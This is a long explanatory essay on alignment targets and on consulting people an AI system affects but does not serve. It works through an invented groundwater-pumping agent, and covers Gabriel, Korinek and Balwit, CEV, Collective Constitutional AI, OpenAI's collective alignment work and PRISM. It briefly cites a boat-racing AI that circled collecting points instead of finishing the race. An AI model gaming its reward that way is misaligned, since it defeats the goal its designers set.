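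Vague entries can hide gaps in the list. "Society" or "the general public" may fairly describe the people affected by a very widespread effect, but it can also be a way to avoid finding out who lives near the boreholes. The auditor should ask what the system does to each group and expect a specific answer, such as one about water levels or failed pumps.

The exclusions deserve at least as much attention as the entries. If the list records no exclusions, the team either stopped looking early or did not write down what it rejected. "They have not raised any concerns" is a particularly bad reason for an exclusion, since people who don't know about a system cannot complain about it. If the list is older than the impact assessment and hasn't changed since, the assessment probably didn't influence it.

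The most direct way to test the list is for an auditor to pick a few of the system's recent decisions, trace their consequences with someone who knows the area, and compare the people they find with those on the list. In the invented case, an afternoon with a map of private wells would be enough. Parent's study of sporting events lacked this kind of independent comparison.

An auditor who checks only for conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 may have little ground for failing even a very poor list under clause 4.2, because that clause lets the organisation decide who is relevant. But the impact assessment must be formal and documented, and it must cover groups of individuals, so the auditor can ask to see where the organisation looked for effects on people who are not its customers.

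## Choosing a kind of alignment target

Listing the well owners helps them only if the alignment target gives the AI agent a reason to act on the list. The main candidates are the principal's wishes, the welfare of society, fair principles, and the wishes people would have if they knew more. These targets can lead the same agent to quite different decisions.

Suppose the agent in the invented water case can choose among three plans. The figures are invented too.

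| Plan | Yearly cost | Private wells that run dry | Water level over fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pump from the cheapest boreholes | $4.0 million | 60 | Falls steadily |
| B: spread the same pumping over more boreholes | $4.3 million | None | Falls steadily |
| C: spread the pumping, pump less, and buy the shortfall from another utility | $5.0 million | None | Stays level |

Compared with plan A, plan B costs each of the 100,000 customers $3 more a year, and plan C costs them $10 more.

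### The principal's instructions and preferences

The simplest target is whatever the principal wants, but the philosopher Iason Gabriel showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that this can mean several things. An agent could follow the principal's instructions, the intention behind them, the preferences that the principal's behaviour reveals, or the preferences the principal would have if they were rational and well informed.

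An agent that takes instructions literally can do things nobody wanted. Gabriel gives the example of an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following the intention behind an instruction avoids this kind of failure, but it doesn't help the well owners much. The managers told the agent to meet demand at the lowest cost, and if they never thought about private wells, they had no intention about them, so the agent will choose plan A.

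Revealed preferences have a similar gap. Many sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, so a company that has never spent money on protecting wells may not care about them, or may not know they exist. An agent that learns only from the company's past decisions can't tell which. An agent that followed informed preferences would choose plan B for managers who would have chosen it if they had known about the wells, but it would still choose plan A for managers who knew and didn't care. Gabriel cites David Hume, who held that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a harmful one.

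So outsiders count only as far as the principal cares about them. People alive today may care about future residents too, but Gabriel expects them to care less about those further in the future.

The law can make up for some of this. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system "directly aligned" if its goals are consistent with those of its operator (whoever creates, runs and controls it), whatever it does to anyone else. Operators have to obey laws and social norms, so their AI systems start with some protection for outsiders. If the invented company's licence forbids it to dry out private wells, a directly aligned agent will choose plan B.

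This works only if the operator obeys the law and the agent does what the operator wants. Korinek and Balwit would therefore impose some norms on AI systems directly. Doing so can also make violations easier to find. For example, it is easier to establish whether lending decisions are biased when an algorithm makes them than it was when individual loan officers did.

The law can also lag behind what AI makes possible. Korinek and Balwit point out that legal limits on mass surveillance would once have been redundant because such surveillance took so much labour. Similarly, a pumping licence written for engineers who adjusted the boreholes once a month may not cover an agent that moves the pumping every hour.

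### Social welfare and externalities

Korinek and Balwit contrast direct alignment with social alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with those of society and considers the welfare of everyone it affects. They give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he doesn't mind and leaves it running, the same behaviour is directly aligned but socially misaligned.

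Externalities make the two kinds of alignment diverge. Korinek and Balwit define an externality as an effect that an AI system has on others without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits. The 60 dry wells are an externality of plan A. A socially aligned agent would internalise it by counting the households' loss against the plan, just as it counts the cost of electricity for the pumps. This target includes any outsider the system affects, even one who doesn't complain and has no influence, although somebody still has to measure the effect.

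But counting a harm doesn't always prevent it. Korinek and Balwit don't want to reduce every externality to zero, and they would accept a very useful AI system that displaces some jobs. Suppose deepening a private well in the invented case costs $10,000. Deepening 60 wells would cost $600,000, which the company would recover in two years because plan A is $300,000 a year cheaper than plan B. An agent that minimises the total cost to everyone could reasonably choose plan A. The households may accept this if the company deepens their wells, but the total cost is the same if the company keeps the money.

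Future residents are harder to compensate. Nobody can get their agreement, and paying them would require something like a fund that nobody spends on anything else for fifty years.

Korinek and Balwit admit that complete social alignment is unattainable. It would require society to rank every option, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that only a dictatorship can always combine individual rankings into a consistent social ranking while meeting a few mild conditions. Having a perfect altruist run the system is a way around this, but a risky one, because the altruist becomes a dictator if he misjudges what society wants or if society changes its mind.

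One possible target is a partial ranking of options, because people may agree that one option is worse than two others without agreeing on which of the two is better. Under this target, a system is socially aligned if it never goes against the rankings on which society generally agrees. Where there is no agreement, the target does not specify what the system should do.

How much agreement counts as "general agreement" matters a great deal to a small group. Korinek and Balwit suggest that near-universal agreement could be enough, so that a few people who favour discrimination can't block a rule against it. But in the invented case, the 2,000 well households make up just under 2 per cent of the customers and households combined, a count that excludes future residents. If 98 per cent agreement is enough, the customers can establish a social preference for plan A even if every well household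 opposes it.

A legal right to keep their water supply would protect the households from this. Korinek and Balwit see rights as a common way for a society to record what it agrees on while leaving other choices open.

The answer also depends on which society the target refers to. Korinek and Balwit apply social alignment to groups as small as a club or a company and as large as humanity, and expect larger groups to agree on less. Plan A might be socially aligned for the company and its customers but misaligned for the district that includes the wells.

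### Fair principles

Gabriel doubts that interests alone can settle what an AI system should do. Punishing an innocent person might serve society's interests by preventing a riot, but it would still be wrong. He prefers a target made of moral principles, which can let people instruct the system while limiting what anyone may tell it to do. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people do as they wish unless they would harm someone else.

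People disagree about moral principles, however, so a developer who encodes its own imposes them on everyone else. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles. He discusses three approaches, which would treat outsiders differently.

One option is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people with different beliefs can each accept for their own reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate. They suit outsiders well because a person has them without being a customer or even knowing about the AI system. But Gabriel notes that the most widely accepted rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, don't settle many decisions, while rights to goods and services have less support. Also, human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a private company's pumping agent.

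Agreement among published codes of AI ethics is poor evidence that the people AI affects also agree. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 documents by Jobin and colleagues, who found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and avoiding harm. But the largest share of the codes came from companies and private industry, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

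Another approach is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Outsiders count because the chooser might be one of them. If you might turn out to depend on a shallow well, you have a strong reason to reject plan A.

There is some evidence that people choose different principles when they do not know their own position. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants in total. Participants behind the veil chose principles that prioritise the worst-off more often than those who knew their position, and were also more likely to endorse such principles on reflection. The effect came from thinking more about fairness, not from political views or attitudes to risk.

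But the veil protects only the people the choosers might turn out to be. If the choosers in the invented case know they will be either customers or well owners, they have little reason to pay for plan C, because plan B already keeps all the wells working. They have a reason to consider plan C only if they might turn out to be people living there fifty years from now.

The third approach combines people's views, either by adding up their preferences or through discussion and voting. Voting can give principles a legitimacy that a thought experiment can't, because real people have endorsed them. But this approach is the least promising of the three for the well owners, who would lose any vote in which the customers just wanted lower bills. Future residents couldn't take part.

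A bargain could be just as bad for people without power, since they have little to offer. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest using impartial deliberation to identify principles for alignment. Deliberation should help a well owner more than bargaining would, if the people deliberating know about her.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) later extended this approach to AI assistants. It treats alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. The assistant has to respond appropriately to the competing claims of the other three, so it can be misaligned even when it does exactly what its user wants. The principles it follows should come from fair, society-wide deliberation. A non-user's claim is part of society's claim. This puts the well owners in a weak position,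 because their customers also belong to society and greatly outnumber them.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that the target should be principles that result from a fair process and that people could accept despite having different beliefs about value. They criticise two popular targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because neither gives enough guidance when several parties have claims. More fundamentally, they object that both neglect the need to justify an AI system's actions to the people it affects.

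If the company owes each affected person a justification, it can't just point to the total benefit. It needs a reason that a household with a dry well could accept, and saving each customer $3 a year probably isn't one. But it owes the customers a justification too, and some claims are stronger than others. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* builds on Gabriel's approach and adds that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength.

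Fair principles can still fail outsiders when someone has to apply them. In a drought, "do not harm bystanders" may conflict with "keep the public supply reliable", and neither principle settles which comes first. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that the principles conflict or don't favour either answer in a substantial portion of preference training data. In those cases, the raters use their own judgment.

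*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this freedom "alignment discretion" and measures it in two preference datasets. It concludes that current methods leave raters too much discretion, with too little scrutiny. Raters who care more about customers than bystanders could therefore weaken a principle that protects outsiders without changing its wording.

### What people would want if they knew more

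Principles that people choose today may contain today's moral mistakes. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a target that could avoid this. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act on a combined version of those wishes.

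If the AI extrapolates only the wishes of the company's managers, outsiders again depend on the managers' consciences, although the managers would at least have thought for longer. Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates the wishes of humanity, so Korinek and Balwit see it as a form of social alignment. Under it, the well owners' own wishes would count. People who don't exist yet have no wishes to extrapolate, so future residents would have to rely on the concern of people alive today.

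A defender of CEV could argue that future residents don't need to be added to the target separately, because if they deserve concern, people who knew more and thought longer would come to feel it.

This is plausible when the harm comes from ignorance. Many customers would gladly pay another $3 a year if they learned that their cheap water was drying out their neighbours' wells. Plan C is a harder test, because a customer could understand the aquifer perfectly and still prefer to keep $10 a year than spend it on strangers who will live there after he is dead. Hume's point applies here too, since knowing more about people doesn't guarantee caring about them. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target at all, given that some humans are sadists.

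CEV also makes decisions hard for outsiders to contest. If the company tells a well owner that a wiser version of her would have agreed to plan A, she has no way to show that this is wrong.

### When a group's wishes decide what happens to one person

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more general objection to building a target from a group's wishes. It uses thought experiments about an AI too powerful for anyone to resist.

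Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49 per cent. The Condorcet criterion, a standard test for voting rules, requires that an option win if it beats every other option one-on-one. An AI that chose its actions by a rule that meets this criterion would hurt the minority as much as possible, even though the majority barely cared. In ordinary politics, the majority would probably drop the idea because it could lead to civil war, but with this AI there would be no such risk.

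One version of CEV is meant to solve this by giving each person a delegate, who negotiates as though a lottery would settle the vote. Even a small minority might win the lottery, so the majority has a reason to compromise. But this also rewards cruelty. If a man wants everyone else to suffer, the other delegates have to offer his delegate something to vote for another outcome, and the worse the suffering he wants, the more they will offer.

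The AI could instead consider only actions that leave nobody worse off. But in a population of billions, every option, including doing nothing, would make someone worse off, so the AI would have no options left.

The post traces all of this to the idea of a group's will. A group has no will until someone chooses a rule for combining its members' wishes, and different rules give completely different results. There is no reason to expect any of these results to be good for a particular member, just as what a person wants may be bad for some of his cells.

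These examples are extreme, and a pumping agent that has to obey the law is very different from an all-powerful AI. But outsiders can lose even when nobody wishes them harm. In the invented case, if every customer votes for the lowest bill and each well household gets one vote, plan A beats each of the other plans by 100,000 votes to 2,000.

The proposed remedy is to give each person meaningful influence over which preferences the AI adopts about them. To show how this differs from following a group's wishes, the post describes Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to keep enjoying it. Everyone else wants the AI to make him stop enjoying it. Nobody in the example values personal autonomy as such, and there are no side effects. An AI that follows the group's wishes will change Dave, while one that gives him meaningful influence over preferences about him will leave him alone. Since no AI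 can do both, the post concludes that designers have to give up the group's wishes as the alignment target.

The example depends on nobody valuing autonomy. Most real people don't want an AI to alter their neighbours' personalities, so an AI that followed their wishes would probably leave Dave alone. But he would still depend on their goodwill, and they could change their minds.

Giving people a personal say seems right for surveillance, manipulation, and anything an AI might do to someone's body or mind. It helps the well owners less, because plan A doesn't involve any preference about them. Their wells run dry as a side effect of the agent trying to supply cheap water.

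The remedy could also cover side effects, but then every customer and every well household would have a say over every plan. If each of them could veto a plan, the company might not be able to pump at all. According to the post, the remedy is necessary for safety but not sufficient. Future residents couldn't use it unless someone acted for them.

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that giving people personal control over even a few private matters can conflict with following preferences that everyone shares.

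One reader replied to the post that developers are unlikely to start with a group target, because an AI that follows instructions is easier to build and developers would rather have it serve their own goals than everyone's. The post's author answered that people could later use an obedient AI to build one that follows a group. If the reader is right, outsiders would still be at risk, because they would be exposed to the developer's wishes instead of the group's.

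### Alignment for whom

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is always for somebody, so the same system can be well aligned for one party and badly aligned for another. LaCroix therefore thinks it is a mistake to talk about "solving" alignment, and would instead ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve that.

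LaCroix uses "principal" more broadly than usual, to include people who are merely affected, and describes three sources of misalignment, all of which are present in the invented case. The objective is to minimise cost, which leaves out the wells. Information is missing on both sides, because the agent has no readings from the wells and the households can't see its plans. The principals also conflict, since customers want low bills and well owners want water. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others; for example, putting a sensor in every well won't help if the target gives the wells no weight.

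LaCroix's real-world example is predictive policing. Arrest records are a better guide to where police have been than to where crime happens. A system that learns from these records sends more police to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. The people who live there are the most affected and the least able to correct the system.

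Including more people can also make a target harder to specify, because a larger group will have fewer specific preferences in common. LaCroix expects that any values everyone shares will be abstractions such as justice and welfare, which are too vague to guide an AI system.

LaCroix's account makes it harder to use the word "aligned" to hide a conflict between parties, but it doesn't determine whose interests should prevail. The water company could accept the whole account and still truthfully reply that its agent is aligned for its customers. Someone who agrees with Gabriel and Keeling could also object that fair principles aren't any one party's values, so a system that follows them is aligned in a sense that doesn't favour anyone. LaCroix would leave conflicts between parties to institutions that keep reviewing the system's objectives and let affected communities contest them.

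### Justifying contested decisions

Institutions like these have to justify their decisions to people who disagree with them. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine whether current alignment methods can provide such a justification. They consider crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. They argue that when reasonable people disagree about a moral question, none of these methods gives enough reason to believe that the AI's answer is correct, or enough political legitimacy to impose it on those who reject it. For example, a well owner could fairly object that the raters know nothing about her aquifer and that she never chose them.

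Supporters of current methods can reply that many decisions aren't controversial, and that developers can correct a model's mistakes without first agreeing on what perfect justice is. This reply is good when people can see the mistakes, but the well owners often can't.

Collecting more opinions doesn't necessarily solve this either. The philosopher Pamela Robinson distinguishes three ways to handle moral disagreement: applying a moral theory, finding a compromise, and treating people's views as evidence about what is right. The last two require knowing what people think, so if nobody asked the well owners, either could lead to a confident answer that ignores them.

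Schuster and Kilov suggest focusing less on how people can take part in training AI and more on how to hold it accountable to the people subject to its decisions. They compare AI to unelected decision-makers such as public health officials and car designers. People usually have good reason to accept even the controversial decisions these experts make, because the decisions are under indirect democratic control and the experts can give reasons that others can challenge. In the invented case, accountability could mean having a public regulator and a written reason for each pumping plan. Future residents can't challenge a plan, but the regulator could ask for reasons on their behalf.

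### What favours each target when the affected are weak

Following the principal's instructions works best for outsiders when the law already protects them. A court can then hold a company responsible, and the agent doesn't need to make difficult moral judgements. If the law doesn't mention private wells, the well owners depend on managers who may not have noticed them.

A social welfare target suits large groups that can't speak for themselves. The 100,000 future residents have no influence, but their losses still count, and with so many people those losses add up to a large total. Principles better protect a small group with a lot to lose. A rule against leaving any household without water applies no matter how many customers would save $3. If the company publishes the rule, a well owner or her lawyer can also quote it.

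Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is more useful as a question to ask decision-makers than as an alignment target. Asking managers whether they would still choose plan A after visiting a house with a dry well might change their minds, and it doesn't require anyone to calculate what humanity would want. A personal say is most useful as a limit on what an AI may do to someone's body, mind or private life, even if everyone else approves.

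A single target can combine several of these kinds. In the invented case, the agent could follow the company's instruction to keep costs down, but consider only plans that leave every household with water. This rules out plan A unless the company deepens the 60 wells before they run dry. The agent could then count a falling water level against a plan when comparing those that remain. Plan C costs each customer $7 a year more than plan B, so the choice between them depends on how much weight the target gives to people who will live there in fifty years.

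## Consulting non-users who can be asked

The company in the invented case could write to every well household, since they all live within two kilometres of the boreholes. It can't ask the people who will live above the aquifer in fifty years whether plan C is worth another $7 a year. Before writing to the households, the company has to decide how it will use their answers, because that determines whom it should ask and what it should do when they disagree.

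### What a consulted person is for

Preference training already collects human judgements on a huge scale. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that developers rarely make clear what those judgements are supposed to contribute, and describes three possibilities.

On the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. A designer who thinks a rater's answer is wrong can overrule it. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, in these terms, writing that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They used 75 per cent agreement with their own answers as a soft cut-off when choosing raters.

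On the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't, such as the correct dose of a medicine or what a community finds offensive. The designers would be unreasonable to ignore this evidence, but they still draw their own conclusions from it.

On the authority model, designers have a reason to follow the raters' decision because of who the raters are, even if the designers disagree with it. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". A single rater hired through a website lacks this authority, but a group may have it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the designers have agreed to accept its decisions.

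| Purpose | Whom to ask | In the invented water case | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Staff who know company policy | Somebody made a mistake |
| Evidence about facts | People who know, however few they are | Well owners, drillers, a hydrologist | Somebody should check |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Customers and well households in proportion | The community is divided |
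| Authority | A random or representative group | A panel chosen by lot from the district | The panel needs a fair way to decide |

A representative sample is a poor way to find out facts, though people often assume it is the fair choice for any consultation. If the company wants to know which pumps sit just below the water level, 20 well owners can tell it more than 1,000 customers can. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular position often notice harms that outsiders miss. When designers want to learn about harms, a wide range of raters therefore matters more than a proportionate sample.

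The right model depends on the kind of question. Whether plan A will dry out a particular well is a question of fact, but reasonable people disagree about whether customers should pay for the water of people not yet born. Coyne thinks only designers or a group with authority can settle the second kind of question. The case for a group with authority gets stronger as the decision affects the public more. Since one system raises both kinds of question, Coyne recommends collecting each kind of judgement separately.

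A developer can't consistently claim that its raters speak for the public while removing the ones who disagree with it. Evidence and authority are compatible, though. People accept a jury's verdict partly because a trial tends to find the truth and partly because the court picked the jurors at random.

### Why a representative sample fails a small group

Well households are just under 2 per cent of the customers and households in the invented case, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. By chance, it could easily contain as few as 11 or as many as 28. Answers from 20 households would give only a rough estimate. If 10 of them reported pump trouble, the true share of well households with pump trouble could be anywhere from about 28 to 72 per cent.

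The households with the most to lose are rarer still. Plan A dries out 60 wells, so a sample of 1,000 would contain 0.6 of those households on average and would have a 55 per cent chance of containing none.

Even when the sample includes well owners, they have little effect on the result. Suppose everyone in the sample rates plans A and B from 1 to 100, and the company picks the plan with the higher average. The 20 well households give plan A the lowest possible score and plan B the highest, which puts plan A behind by 20 × 99 = 1,980 points. The 980 customers cancel this out if they prefer plan A by just over two points each, and a customer who barely cares might prefer it by that much to save $3 a year.

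A bigger sample makes the estimates more precise without giving the well owners any more weight. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed representative samples from five countries, totalling 15,000 people. A sample of that size from the water district would include about 294 well households, enough to estimate their views to within six percentage points, but those households would still have 2 per cent of the vote.

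Demographic quotas don't solve this either. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing ad hoc pools of raters with panels chosen by lot to match the population, but warns that quotas are imperfect proxies for people's values and can miss viewpoints unrelated to the chosen attributes. A panel could match the water district on age, gender and ethnicity without including anyone who has a well.

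### Oversampling, separate panels and vetoes

Oversampling means deliberately recruiting more of a small group than its share of the population. If the company surveyed 800 customers and 200 well households, it could estimate the households' views to within about seven percentage points. To calculate a result for the whole district, it would then have to give each well household's answer about a tenth of its normal weight, so that the group again made up 2 per cent of the total. If it skipped this step, each well household would count 12.5 times as much as a customer, and the group would still lose a vote by 800 to 200. So oversampling is a good way to gather evidence, as long as the company reports the well households' answers separately, but it doesn't protect them in a vote. With only 2,000 well households, the company could also ask them all.

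In a separate panel, the well households can discuss the plan among themselves, hear from an engineer and raise problems that a questionnaire would have missed. Three neighbours who each blamed an old pump may realise that their wells failed in the same week. These discussions are particularly useful for people who don't yet know that the system affects them. But a panel that never meets the customers can easily recommend whatever costs them most, and the company can ignore its report.

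Of the three, only a veto lets an outnumbered group stop a decision. It also lets the group block a good plan or demand payment for allowing it, so it is safer to restrict the veto to a particular harm, such as leaving a household without water. The veto also works better if it belongs to the people who would suffer that harm, rather than to the well households as a group. Plan A dries out 60 of the group's 2,000 wells, so the households with deep wells could outvote the ones that would lose their water.

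### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the best-known public consultation about a model's principles with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They asked 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, what rules an AI chatbot should follow (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

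Huang and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The people this excluded were almost certainly non-users. In a March 2023 survey the researchers cite, only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded many people. Someone who had read about chatbots but never used one could still take part, though the researchers did not seek out such people.

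Participants voted on short statements and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, and they cast 38,252 votes. Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus:

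GAC = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

A statement that 90 per cent of each group supports scores 0.81. If support in one group falls to 30 per cent, the score drops to 0.27. The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, which gave them as many ideas as Anthropic's own constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of rule by the majority. This is a little harsh, because either opinion group could block a statement that the other supported, but it is fair for a minority too small to form its own group. If the sample contained 20 well households and the software put them all in an opinion group of 350, their unanimous opposition would lower that group's support by less than six percentage points. The formula would protect them only if the organisers defined the groups by how the system affects people. If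 90 per cent of customers and 5 per cent of well households then supported Plan A, it would score 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two performed about equally well in language and mathematics. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also included a principle, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, against injuring a human being or letting one come to harm through inaction. This covers strangers as well as users, so people who expect to use a system may still speak up for those who don't. However, the constitution left the model to decide how to trade one principle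 off against another.

### OpenAI's collective alignment work

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. The survey tested public support for the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Participants had to be able to read English. They varied in how much they used AI, but OpenAI describes no attempt to recruit non-users as a group with interests of their own.

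Each participant ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI also had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the changes included new guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

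The participants judged each prompt on its own, and a persuasive political message may look harmless when a single user asks for it. OpenAI's reviewers were cautious partly because they also had to consider whether a permissive rule would allow manipulation on a mass scale, a risk that matters a great deal to outsiders. In that part of the process, it was company staff who considered third parties. A panel that considers one request at a time could easily approve something that harms other people when millions of users do it.

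A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used answers from the same participants to explain their rankings. It released about 15,000 criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid, covering 986 prompts. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. It multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a lone objector keeps some influence. For example, a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average. The shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say that it often reflects the group's dominant views. They offer CoVal as a research tool for comparing models and do not report using it to change a model's behaviour.

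### PRISM and what its participants wanted

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. The participants described how they wanted an AI to behave, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies.

At least 84 per cent of PRISM's participants had used a language model before, so at most about 240 had not. But PRISM asked even these people to start their own conversations and rate the replies, which made them users for the purposes of the study. It recorded which replies they liked, but little about how they would want an AI to treat them when somebody else gives the instructions.

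One of its experiments shows the sampling problem in real data. Kirk and colleagues let different groups choose their favourite model and then measured how well everyone liked the choice. In the US sample, models chosen by groups of 100 white participants did better on average for the whole population than models chosen by representative groups of 100, but non-white participants were worse off. No single model was the favourite more than 45 per cent of the time.

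The PRISM project produced a dataset and didn't change any model, but other researchers have trained models on the data. For example, *PRISM-X* (2026) uses it in experiments on fine-tuning models for individual users. Personalisation can satisfy two users who like different styles, but it can't resolve a conflict between a user and her neighbour.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) reanalysed what the participants had asked for, sorting all 1,500 written descriptions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49 per cent, while most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter. Participants meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to report unpopular views. The percentages are approximate because two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately.

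In the survey, people described the characteristics and personality an AI should have, writing about 40 words each on whatever came to mind, so we can't infer from their answers that they don't care about bystanders. A developer who wants to know how an AI should treat people outside the conversation has to ask about that directly.

### Participation without power

In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban policy, ranked public participation on an eight-rung ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed consultation, the fourth rung, as tokenism when used on its own, because officials can listen to people and then ignore them.

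Mona Sloane and colleagues applied a similar criticism to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warning that companies can use participation to make a harmful system look respectable. Abeba Birhane and colleagues also warned, in *Power to the People?*, that companies can co-opt participation for their own ends. Recent evidence gives these critics some support. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) reviews efforts to make alignment data more inclusive and finds that participants supply input but have no power over the final model. A broader survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), concludes that developers have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

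A defender of consultation can reply that people's answers can help them even when they have no power. If a well owner tells the company how deep her pump is, and the company enters the figure into the agent's data, she may keep her water without having a vote. Giving the public full control could make things worse for her, since a panel that reflects the district would be 98 per cent customers. Coyne adds that leaving decisions with the developer makes it clear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

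These are good reasons to consult people without handing over the decision. But a company that only consults people is still wrong to claim that the public decided. The reasons also hold only if the company uses what it hears, and the well owner can't make it do that.

### Consulting people about a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model raises a different problem. The pumping agent has a limited set of actions and affects people in one district, but the language model inside it may also write school reports and screen job applications. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh et al., 2024) argues that participation works best in a specific setting, where people can see what is at stake. If a well owner were asked how a language model should behave in general, they would have little reason to mention groundwater.

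Suresh and colleagues propose a layer between the general model and the finished product, where people in one field could develop data and rules that many products share. For example, well owners from several districts could help write rules for every AI agent that manages an aquifer. Each small group would then not have to negotiate with each company separately.

Another response is to break development into stages. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) identifies decisions in which the public could have a say, including the choice of training data, training objectives, and the data sources a system uses once it is running. The choice of data sources is a very practical one to consult on in the water case, because well owners can ask that the agent receive readings from their wells without having an opinion about neural networks.

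Neither proposal helps with uses of the model that nobody foresees. The general model would still need some default concern for people its developer never consulted.

### Answers that are not stable preferences

All of this assumes that the people consulted have views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings in preference training do not reflect genuine preferences. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people answered the same political questions months apart and often gave answers that seemed random. People who have no opinion often give one to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

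Using PRISM and another dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of what was harmful on 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, so a larger sample alone would not remove it.

They don't conclude that developers should stop asking people. They think a preference is more likely to be real if it stays the same over time and under different wording, fits the person's other views, and predicts what she does. A well owner's wish to keep her water would probably pass these tests. Her opinion on how an AI agent should share water during a drought might not, if she first heard of the agent that morning. The company could explain the plan beforehand, include "don't know" as an answer, and ask again a few weeks later in different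 words.

Removing inconsistent answers to reduce noise could also remove the non-users, because people who have never used a system may well answer less consistently than those who think about it every day. The company should check who is left after filtering, and follow up with people whose answers changed before discarding those answers.

### How an auditor can recognise a show of consultation

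Coyne calls it "misattribution" when a process doesn't match its public description. A developer might say that representatives of the public made a decision when its own staff could overrule them, which makes the developer seem less responsible for the result than it is. An auditor can check for this by comparing the public claim with the instructions to participants, the rules for removing them, and the record of who had the final say.

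The timing is also easy to check. If the water company signed a contract for plan A in March and invited the well owners to a meeting in April, the meeting couldn't have affected the choice. The auditor should ask which options were still open when the consultation began, and what answer would have led the company to choose differently. A consultation that changes nothing may still be genuine, because people sometimes agree with the existing plan. But if nobody at the company can describe an answer that would have changed the plan, the consultation was probably just for appearances.

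The auditor should also ask how many people took part from each group on the list of those affected. A consultation of one thousand representative residents may not include anyone who has a well.

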